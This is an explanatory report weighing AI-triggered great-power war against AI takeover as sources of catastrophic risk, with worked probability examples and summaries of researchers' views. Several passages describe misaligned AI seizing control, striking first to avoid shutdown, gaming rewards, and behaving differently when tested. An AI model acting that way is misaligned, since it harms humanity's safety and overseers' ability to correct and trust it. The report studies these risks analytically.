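# AI-triggered great-power war as a share of total AI catastrophe risk

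## What is being compared, and how a share of risk is measured

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe in more than one way. AI systems might escape human control and seize power, or the technology might bring the most powerful states into conflict and lead to nuclear war. Researchers have studied loss of control more closely, and many treat it as the main danger. Whether it is depends on how likely it is that an AI catastrophe this century, if one happens, would be a war between great powers.

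A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Today that means chiefly the United States, China and Russia. The last all-out war between great powers, World War II, killed about 66 million people, according to *Great power conflict*, a study by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. All three powers now have nuclear weapons, and each relies on deterrence, the threat to retaliate against an attacker. The threat is credible only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide much of this capability because they are hard to find. When two rivals both have it, neither can start an all-out war without being destroyed itself. Deterrence can still fail through escalation, in which violence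 or threats increase during a crisis or war, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, one or more misaligned systems seize control from humanity and keep it. People who fear a takeover usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Such a system, or a government that controlled it, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. This possibility links the risk of takeover to the risk of great-power war. A government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage first has a motive for preventive war, a war it begins now because it expects to be weaker later.

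The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the existential risk from AI he found most plausible was an AI system "seizing control of the future". In the same passage, reproduced in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he added that experts disagree about which threat from AI is the greatest.

### How war entered the discussion

In May and June 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security on how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly weaken strategic stability, the condition in which adversaries have no great incentive to provoke each other, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted their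 opinions into camps. "Complacents" thought that the tasks that would upset the balance, such as telling real launchers from decoys, were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" expected that algorithms would frighten adversaries even if they barely worked, and would fail if anyone used them. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could trick or corrupt an AI system. This might make things worse, or it might make them better, since a state that can fool its rival's tracking system keeps its own missiles safe.

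Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system damages stability if a rival believes it works, even if it doesn't. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, a commentary for a wider public, Lohn and Geist (2018) concluded that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a nuclear weapon.

The RAND study mostly set superintelligence aside. Geist and Lohn reasoned that a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war and a malevolent one would have many other means of causing extinction, so nuclear policy would hardly matter in either case. They concentrated on AI that outperforms people at many tasks but still makes mistakes. That is a sensible choice for a study of nuclear strategy, but it means that the war they feared and the takeover that others fear rest on different assumptions about how AI develops. Adding the two risks together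 therefore requires judging how likely each kind of AI is and which comes first.

A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added the category of structural risk, the harm a technology does by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Analysts had mostly sorted the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both of those categories concern the last step in a chain of causes. The paper's historical example of structural risk is the European railroad system before World War I. The trains ran as intended and no single person misused them, but their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war.

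The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. Suppose AI lets one state track another's submarines and missile launchers. The second state, even if it wants only to defend itself, then has reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the means to retaliate. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

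Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, classifies war as misuse rather than as a structural risk because human decisions are its main cause, and reserves "accident" for events such as a takeover. The label doesn't change the size of the risk, but it may change survey answers, because an expert asked about "misuse" may well think of terrorists before thinking of a superpower worried that its submarines are vulnerable.

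### Which wars count

Martin writes of wars "caused or worsened" by AI. These are distinct effects, though a single technology can have both. AI makes a war more likely when it gives a government a new reason to fight, or when it confuses a crisis that people would otherwise have settled. It makes a war deadlier when it speeds up the invention of new weapons, or when it speeds up the fighting so much that, as 80,000 Hours warns, leaders have less time to negotiate a halt.

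An AI-triggered war is a great-power war that would not have happened, or not at that scale, without developments in AI, whether people or machines make the final decision. A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI and took the course it would have taken anyway would not qualify, even if it involved many autonomous drones. If AI-designed weapons raised the same war's death toll from a hundred thousand to a hundred million, the additional deaths would be attributed to AI.

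A war that a misaligned AI wages against people, for instance by firing missiles at cities to break human resistance, counts as an AI takeover rather than a great-power war. Some cases fall between the two, such as a misaligned AI that provokes two governments into fighting each other, and these need a rule for dividing one catastrophe among several causes.

### Counting only the added risk

80,000 Hours counts about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years, and several of the disputes that might start another, such as those over Taiwan or the border between China and India, would exist without AI. A forecast of war between the United States and China therefore includes both wars that AI would cause and wars that would happen without it. The comparison should include only the added risk, which is the probability of a great-power war with advanced AI minus the probability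 without it.

Write *p*₁ for the probability with advanced AI, *p*₀ for the probability without it, and *H* for the average harm per war. In its basic form, the expected harm from AI-triggered war is the added probability times the average harm:

*E*(war) = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

War's share of the total is that figure divided by the expected harm from all AI catastrophes, takeover and war included:

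Share = *E*(war) ÷ *E*(all AI catastrophes)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20 percent without advanced AI and 25 percent with it, and that such a war would kill 800 million people on average. AI then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war, for an expected toll of 40 million deaths. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion people, for an expected toll of 80 million. If AI poses no other catastrophic risk, war accounts for 40 million of the 120 million expected deaths from AI, or one third.

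The basic formula leaves out the wars that would have happened anyway and that AI makes deadlier. With *H*₀ for the average harm of a war without advanced AI and *H*₁ for the average harm with it, the full expression is:

*E*(war) = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*₁ + *p*₀ × (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

If the average war would kill 400 million people without AI and 800 million with it, the added wars still contribute 40 million expected deaths. The extra deadliness contributes another 80 million (20 percent of 400 million), which raises war's share from a third to 60 percent. Deadliness contributes twice as much because wars that would have happened without AI are four times as likely as the added ones. An estimate that considers only whether AI will start a war can therefore miss most of the harm.

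All of these quantities are hard to estimate. Nobody can observe *p*₀, since nobody will see this century unfold without advanced AI, and the historical evidence is ambiguous. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at the old rate of two great-power wars per century, the world had about a 20 percent chance of avoiding one in the eight decades after 1945. The absence of such a war suggests that they have become rarer, but it could also be luck. An error of a few percentage points in *p*₀ could be as large as the whole difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁, so it is safer to estimate the difference directly by asking how AI would cause a war.

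The difference could also be negative. Some experts at the RAND workshops thought that a proven AI adviser might reduce human error in a crisis and make each side's intentions easier to read. If these effects outweighed the harmful ones, AI would prevent more wars than it caused.

*H* is also hard to estimate, because average harm is far greater than typical harm. Across the 95 wars between states in the dataset that 80,000 Hours uses, the median number of battle deaths was 8,000 and the mean was 334,000. A few enormous wars account for nearly all of the deaths. For AI-triggered war, the chance of the very worst war therefore matters more to the sum than a best guess about the harm of a typical one.

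### Deaths, or the loss of the future

The choice of how to measure harm can change the estimated share of risk severalfold. One measure is deaths, which suits the idea of a global catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. The other is the permanent loss of humanity's future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *What is existential security?* summarizes Ord's definition as covering extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can undo.

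In a classic example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Maheshwari retells in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population. Measured in deaths, that war is almost as bad as extinction. Parfit thought killing the last 1 percent would make by far the greater difference, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time. As an existential risk, a war therefore counts only in proportion to the chance that humanity fails to recover.

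The invented numbers above, without the allowance for deadlier wars, show how much this matters. Suppose that one AI-triggered war in a hundred permanently ends humanity's prospects, and that a takeover always does.

| Yardstick | AI-triggered war | AI takeover | War's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, if a takeover kills everyone | 40 million | 80 million | 33% |
| Expected deaths, if a takeover kills half of humanity and rules the rest | 40 million | 40 million | 50% |
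| Chance of permanent loss | 0.05% | 1% | about 5% |

A takeover that left most people alive would seem mild if measured by deaths, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never regained control of a future worth having.

The existential measure is somewhat imprecise because "existential catastrophe" can be defined in several ways. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions. If a catastrophe is existential only when it actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, survivors of a nuclear war could not know for generations whether the war was existential. If the loss of *expected* value is what matters, the war would qualify immediately, provided it made recovery sufficiently unlikely. The probability of an existential catastrophe is a forecast under either definition. But a count of existential catastrophes leaves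 out a war that worsens humanity's prospects without ruining them, while a sum of lost expected value includes it and so slightly raises war's share of the risk.

Greaves also points out that how bad extinction would be depends on contested ethical views. If the value of a world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, early extinction is an enormous loss. On views that give weight only to benefits and harms for particular people, it is much less clear how much is lost when future people never exist. Empirical evidence can't settle which view is right, so two people can agree on every probability and still assign war very different shares of the risk.

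### War as a risk factor

This report has so far treated war as a direct cause, the event that itself kills people or ends humanity's prospects. War can also make other kinds of catastrophe more likely, besides any harm it does directly. Ord calls anything that does this a risk factor. The concept comes from public health, where researchers estimate how much illness of any kind would disappear if nobody smoked.

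Ord described the corresponding test for war in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Great-power war's contribution is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if a button could rule out such war for the next century. Ord guessed that this was about a tenth of the total. That figure covers every great-power war, with or without AI behind it, and catastrophes of every kind, so it is not an estimate of AI-triggered war's share of AI catastrophe risk. It also includes effects that occur without any fighting, because states that do not expect to fight each other cooperate more and build fewer weapons. As an example of how rivalry can erode caution, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained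 an advantage in speed.

The contributions measured by Ord's test need not add up to 100 percent. For example, a misaligned AI might take over only because a war had led governments to abandon their precautions. Removing either the war or the misaligned AI would prevent the takeover, so each gets full credit for the same catastrophe. A table of direct causes would list the event once, under takeover, and omit the war.

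Ord called the concept of a risk factor dangerous, since almost anything people already care about can pass for one, and a factor's size depends on the size of the risk it increases. A more likely takeover therefore reduces war's share as a direct cause but can make an AI-triggered war matter more as a risk factor. In the example above, a 5 percent added chance of war contributed 0.05 percentage points of existential risk directly. If the chance of takeover were 20 percent and such a war raised it to 30 percent, the same 5 percent would contribute another 0.5 percentage points, ten times as much.

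## The view that AI takeover outweighs war

Researchers can attribute most of AI's catastrophe risk to takeover without thinking war is unlikely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list war among the large-scale dangers of advanced AI, because new capabilities could undermine deterrence and give states a reason to strike first. But they think humanity would probably survive such a war, and doubt it would survive a takeover. All of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

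### Four arguments

The best-known argument is that a takeover would be permanent. Wars between states end, and people can rebuild if enough of them survive, but a system able to seize control from humanity could also stop people from taking it back. If what matters is humanity's whole future, one takeover is therefore far worse than one war. MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME, that humanity has overcome other challenges by learning from its mistakes and trying again, but that nobody would be left to try again after an AI takeover. The argument assumes that the survivors of a nuclear war could recover, which not everyone accepts.

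Another argument concerns motives. States fight for territory, security or influence, and none of these aims requires killing everyone. But people could interfere with almost any goal a misaligned superintelligence had, by switching it off or, as Scher and colleagues point out, by building a competing AI. The superintelligence would therefore have a reason to leave no one able to resist, which makes a takeover more likely than a war to reach everyone.

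An AI could attack people without hating them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side then has an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. An AI might also kill people as a side effect of using up resources they need. But an AI with a reason to disempower people may not have a reason to kill them, so a takeover could cause fewer deaths than a nuclear war.

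The third argument is that the great powers could fight a nuclear war without AI, so only the added risk of war is attributable to AI, whereas the whole risk of takeover is. Even if nuclear war and takeover were equally dangerous overall, AI would add less to the risk of war. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small. Rendall and colleagues note fears that AI could help states invent new biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defense. If any of these happened, the existing arsenals would be a poor guide to how much risk AI had added.

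The final argument is that if someone eventually builds a superintelligence that can overrule any government, it will decide humanity's future, whichever state won the last war before it arrived. Rendall and colleagues put this in terms of international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above the states. A superintelligence could place one state above all the others, but if it escaped human control it could take that position itself. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its opponents, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its builder along with everyone else.

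On this reasoning, a war matters mainly because it could change when people build superintelligence and how carefully they do it. Factories in Taiwan produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war that destroyed them might delay superintelligence by years. A war could also lead governments to drop their precautions and build superintelligence sooner.

### Ord's figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, his term for misaligned AI, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he repeated these figures and declined to replace them, because he had rounded them heavily and thought that none had moved far. He did say that the risk from nuclear war had gone up, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, he expected nuclear arsenals to grow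 again, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn. For AI, he saw changes in both directions and no clear trend.

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low partly because scientists know of no way that an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction. He also had not found a solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. The low figure does not mean he thought nuclear war improbable. He rated great-power war much higher as a risk factor than nuclear war as a direct cause.

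To apply the accounting argument to Ord's two numbers, suppose that 1 in 1,000 is the existential risk from nuclear war without advanced AI, and that AI doubles it. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk through nuclear war and 10 through takeover, so war's direct share of the two is about 1 percent. The shares would be equal only if AI made nuclear war's existential risk about a hundred times as large.

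Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If his takeover estimate were three times too high and his nuclear war estimate three times too low, takeover would still be about 11 times as great a risk as nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that the errors could be much larger, and also finds it unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly discusses systems that seize power, but the label might also include systems that work as intended and destabilize nuclear strategy as a byproduct. In that case, part of his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI would be risk from war.

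### Yudkowsky and Soares: risking war to prevent takeover

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the most extreme form of the view. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what the model will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win. These goals may not be the ones its trainers intended. Evolution, for example, selected people for survival and reproduction, and they ended up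 craving ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange goals and little use for human beings. In a conflict, they think, humanity would do about as well as a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army.

Anyone who accepts all this has reason to prefer almost any war to a superintelligence. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky called on governments to declare that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He and Soares argue in the book that states must be prepared to bomb unregistered data centers even if this risks nuclear war.

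Scher and colleagues describe the kind of ban that such threats would protect. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think the ban would also reduce other dangers, including conflict between states, so they don't see a general trade-off between preventing takeover and preventing war.

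In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky describes a case where the two conflict. He imagines that North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He argues that the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down and, if it refuses, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, but he would strike despite the risk. He opposes any first use of nuclear weapons by the states enforcing the ban. He also thinks that blunt warnings make war less likely, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British diplomatic language for weakness.

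Whether such a strike is worth the risk depends on the probabilities and on how harm is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 800 million people. Suppose also that it removes a 1 percent chance that the data center produces a superintelligence that kills all 8 billion. Each risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the strike leaves expected deaths unchanged. But if, as assumed before, one such war in a hundred permanently ends humanity's prospects, the strike adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and removes 1 percentage point. People who care most about future generations will therefore accept the strike at a much lower probability of takeover than people who count deaths.

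A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that nearly everyone would call the proposals in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* deranged if the risk were about 1 percent, and that nearly everyone would support them if it were 50 percent or more. The commenter presumably meant the total risk from AI. The risk from any single data center would be lower, which makes the case for bombing it harder to make.

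If a strike on a data center led to war between two great powers, that war would count as AI-triggered under the definition used here. So the policy could increase the risk of AI-triggered war, even though its supporters consider takeover the far greater danger. A strike on North Korea would not count unless a great power came to its defense.

### How much depends on misalignment

The probability of a takeover is the product of three others:

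*P*(takeover) = *P*(someone builds superintelligence) × *P*(it is misaligned, if built) × *P*(it gains control, if misaligned)

Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that the second and third terms are close to 1. AI developers can pause, run tests and make changes, which no one could do during evolution, and they might use today's models to help align the next ones. A misaligned system might still fail to take over if other AI models monitored it, if companies guarded their systems better, or if many aligned AIs opposed it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but finds that they do too little to defend their other premises.

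Evidence from existing systems has not settled how likely misalignment is. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar called this evidence "concerning but inconclusive." Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to ignore the finish line and drive in circles because this earned the most points. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power.

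By 2026 there were more reasons to worry about AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems now knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior, which makes good test results less reassuring. Even so, they describe the likelihood of a misaligned superintelligence as controversial. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, has not visibly escaped human control.

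In 2024, Ord took a more hopeful view of how language models learn. He observed that they have read an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining problem is to make them care about human values, not to teach them what those values are. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such optimism that researchers can learn little about an AI strong enough to kill everyone by studying one weak enough to test safely. Kraus sees no good reason to expect such a sharp break between the two.

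Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, a 25 percent chance that it is misaligned, and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned one gains control. The chance of a takeover is then 10 percent, the same as Ord's figure. If alignment proves tractable and the chance of misalignment falls to 1 percent, the chance of a takeover falls to 0.4 percent. If AI still adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk through nuclear war, war's share of the total rises from about 1 percent to 20 percent. War might even cause more expected deaths than takeover. A 0.4 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected toll of 32 million, compared with 40 million from the wars that AI adds in the earlier example.

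If a takeover happened, its permanence and the motive behind it would still make it worse than a war. But severity alone can't make an unlikely takeover the larger risk. The accounting argument doesn't depend on misalignment, since AI would still be responsible only for the war risk it added.

The weakest argument is that superintelligence will decide the future regardless of who won the last war. An aligned superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended, and Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to demand systems that serve their own interests rather than humanity's. It would then matter a great deal which state controlled the system, and a war over who built it first could determine the future.

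## The view that AI-triggered war deserves as much weight as takeover, or more

A government could use even a perfectly aligned AI against a rival, so solving the alignment problem would leave the danger of war in place even though it would remove most of the danger of takeover. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI might take over. A small group might use an aligned AGI to dominate the world. A state might start a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI. Repeated disruptions might add up to an irreversible collapse. Competition might push people to gradually hand power to well-behaved AI systems. Alignment research directly addresses only the first of these, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that an aligned AGI might help with the others.

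They argue that rejecting one of these dangers gives little reason to reject the others. If a misaligned takeover turns out to be unrealistic, deliberate misuse may even become more likely. So could war, since a state has more to fear from a rival's AGI if that AGI reliably obeys. The remedy for war might be an agreement between the United States and China that leaves the loser of an AGI race no reason to attack, which machine learning can't produce. A race also leaves governments less time to negotiate such an agreement.

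Few people who make these arguments put war ahead of takeover outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call nuclear instability an "underrepresented" AI risk, which is consistent with thinking takeover is worse. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: war, falling behind a rival, and losing control of AI. They regard war as an old danger in a new form, and loss of control as the new danger that could threaten human survival.

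### Ingredients that already exist

A great-power war depends much less on new developments than a takeover does, since a takeover requires a misaligned AI far more capable than today's. The world already has about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and the great powers have disputes that could lead to war. They have also come close to fighting by accident. 80,000 Hours recounts how an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet fighters set out to intercept it and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it, but the pilot found his way out before they met.

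80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Most of that risk may have nothing to do with AI, but if AI accounted for even a tenth of it, that would be about three percentage points.

AI could trigger a great-power war well before anyone builds AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but have no good way to measure a rival's AI. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both could expect to win. The same could happen if one enters a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already crippled its forces.

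Faster progress would add to the danger. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Chris Blattman's five reasons why leaders fight wars that leave almost everyone worse off: they don't bear the costs, they want honor or revenge, they are unsure of the enemy's strength, neither side can trust an agreement to last, or they misjudge the situation. A fast AI takeoff, in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than before, could aggravate most of these.

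Agreements would become less reliable because states keep them partly out of fear of retaliation. A state with a large enough technological lead might lose that fear, so others would have less reason to trust its promises, and a state that was falling behind might prefer to fight early. Uncertainty would grow because each side would have more secrets. A state with a powerful new weapon might be unable to demonstrate it without helping its rival copy or counter it. Leaders would also have less time to understand what was happening, and no similar experience to learn from. If the changes frightened people, national pride might grow and make it harder to compromise over who controls AI.

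AI might instead make war less likely, for example by helping states verify treaties. But even not knowing whether AI would raise or lower the risk can be a reason for alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over some period is 2 percent, and that a takeoff is as likely to multiply it by ten as to divide it by ten. The risk would then be either 20 percent or 0.2 percent, which averages to about 10 percent, five times the original risk. This result depends on assuming that multiplying and dividing by ten are equally likely. If a takeoff were instead as likely to add one percentage point as to subtract one, the average risk would stay at 2 percent.

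### Routes from military AI to nuclear war

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined which military uses of AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They looked at swarms of autonomous weapons and the links between AI and nuclear weapons, and found the nuclear links much more dangerous.

Maas and colleagues discussed an estimate that $40 million would buy a swarm of small armed drones large enough to kill 100,000 people. They doubted that manufacturers could soon supply enough drones for a global catastrophe, and cited a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. That forecast is out of date, because the war in Ukraine has since turned attack drones into a mass-produced weapon. Their stronger argument today is that states that want to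 kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons, which are more destructive.

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

- A government could let AI authorize launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave people less time to decide.
- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electrical grid.
- AI-generated disinformation could mislead leaders during a crisis.
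- AI could help an attacker to hack the systems that control nuclear weapons.
- Better surveillance could threaten submarines and other second-strike forces.

These could lead to a deliberate attack by a state that thinks it can win, or to a mistaken one by a state that misreads the evidence. A third party could also start the war, for instance by hacking one nuclear power's systems and leading it to blame another. Some of the six are much less likely than others. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that few states seem interested in automating launch decisions.

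Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share many of these concerns, but they also describe how autonomous weapons could contribute to nuclear war. Drones could do enormous damage without clearly crossing a line that would justify a nuclear response. The victim might eventually threaten military force to stop the attacks, and the conflict could then escalate.

### How smaller wars could spread

Great powers can also be drawn into other people's wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't begin between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. To describe how such a conflict could become a great-power war, they multiply four rates:

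*P*(great-power war) = rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

The last term is the share of dangerous escalations that nobody stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 smaller wars in a decade. Great powers back opposing sides in 20 percent of them, 5 percent of those escalate dangerously, and diplomacy stops 90 percent of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.05 per decade. If AI reduced diplomacy's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, the expected number would double. A modest drop in the success rate can therefore greatly increase the risk of war when the rate has been very high.

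The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, although Chinese and American troops did fight in Korea. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this record to crisis management, since the dangers were real. American early-warning systems alone gave 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. But leaders had hours to make decisions, ways to talk to each other, some distance from the forces they sponsored, and a shared understanding of what might provoke a nuclear response.

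AI could weaken several of these protections. Autonomous weapons might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and disinformation might make it harder for leaders to communicate. But proxy wars can help great powers avoid fighting each other, because a sponsor can deny its involvement. Kempkey and colleagues note that tensions between Russia and NATO escalated in 2022 when Russia stopped relying on proxies in eastern Ukraine and invaded openly. AI might also improve early warning.

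They judge it "somewhat likely" that this route will make great-power war more probable, but add that the increase may be small. They ask whether smaller wars come within a factor of ten of great-power wars as a source of catastrophic risk. They don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they don't compare the two quantitatively, and their work can't show what share of AI's total risk comes from either.

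### War as a cause of other catastrophes

Tse (2018) argued in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* that a great-power war would make other global catastrophes more likely, partly by encouraging states to develop unsafe technologies. Rivalry can encourage this even without a war. 80,000 Hours notes that the world's nuclear arsenals grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed a treaty banning them in 1972.

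Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to take time and money away from alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. The same rivalry would then increase the risk of both war and takeover.

Great-power war might contribute a lot to existential risk indirectly. In *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and he guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of it. That is about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause. He considered war's contribution larger than most of the individual risks he had examined, and larger than all natural risks combined.

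This is one of the best reasons to give war more weight than it gets in a list of direct causes. But the 1.7 points include wars unrelated to AI and probably overlap with the 10 points Ord assigned to misaligned AI, so adding the two would count some catastrophes twice.

### An estimate that splits the risk in half

A team that entered a 2023 essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, put the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12 percent if someone develops AGI by 2070. The team attributed half of that risk to causes other than loss of control.

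They began with forecasts from the website Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives about 17 percent. The team divided this by 65 percent, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

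To divide up the 26 percent, they built 16 scenarios from four questions: whether competition is intense or mild, whether AI advances quickly or slowly, whether one AI or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario they estimated how likely loss of control was to be the cause of the catastrophe, and how likely humanity was to recover. Apart from small rounding differences, the results were:

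| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

War is only part of "other causes", which also includes engineered pandemics, permanent dictatorship and the slow erosion of human values. The team gave no separate figure for war. War would have to make up 95 percent of the category to match loss of control. If it made up a third, it would contribute 2 percentage points, or about 17 percent of the existential risk from AGI. The team counted a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AGI helped to bring it about.

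The even split also depends on a pessimistic view of recovery. The team's figures imply that about 35 percent of the catastrophes from other causes would be permanent. If only 5 percent were, the other causes would contribute less than 1 percentage point to existential risk, and their share of it would fall from half to about 13 percent. Those causes account for almost two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe, whether or not it is permanent.

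The starting figure of 26 percent may also leave out many of the wars that the team then tried to identify within it. Metaculus treated nuclear war and AI failure as separate causes of catastrophe, and a forecaster who expected AI to help start a nuclear war may well have counted that war under nuclear war. The later steps rest largely on the team's own guesses, so the result is better evidence that war could matter than that it matters as much as takeover.

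### Whether many routes make a large risk

Having many routes to war doesn't make war likely if each route is improbable. Six independent routes that each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing war give a total chance of about 0.6 percent, less than a single route with a 1 percent chance. The number of routes is also somewhat arbitrary. Tracking submarines and tracking mobile missile launchers could count as one route or two, but counting them separately doesn't make war more likely.

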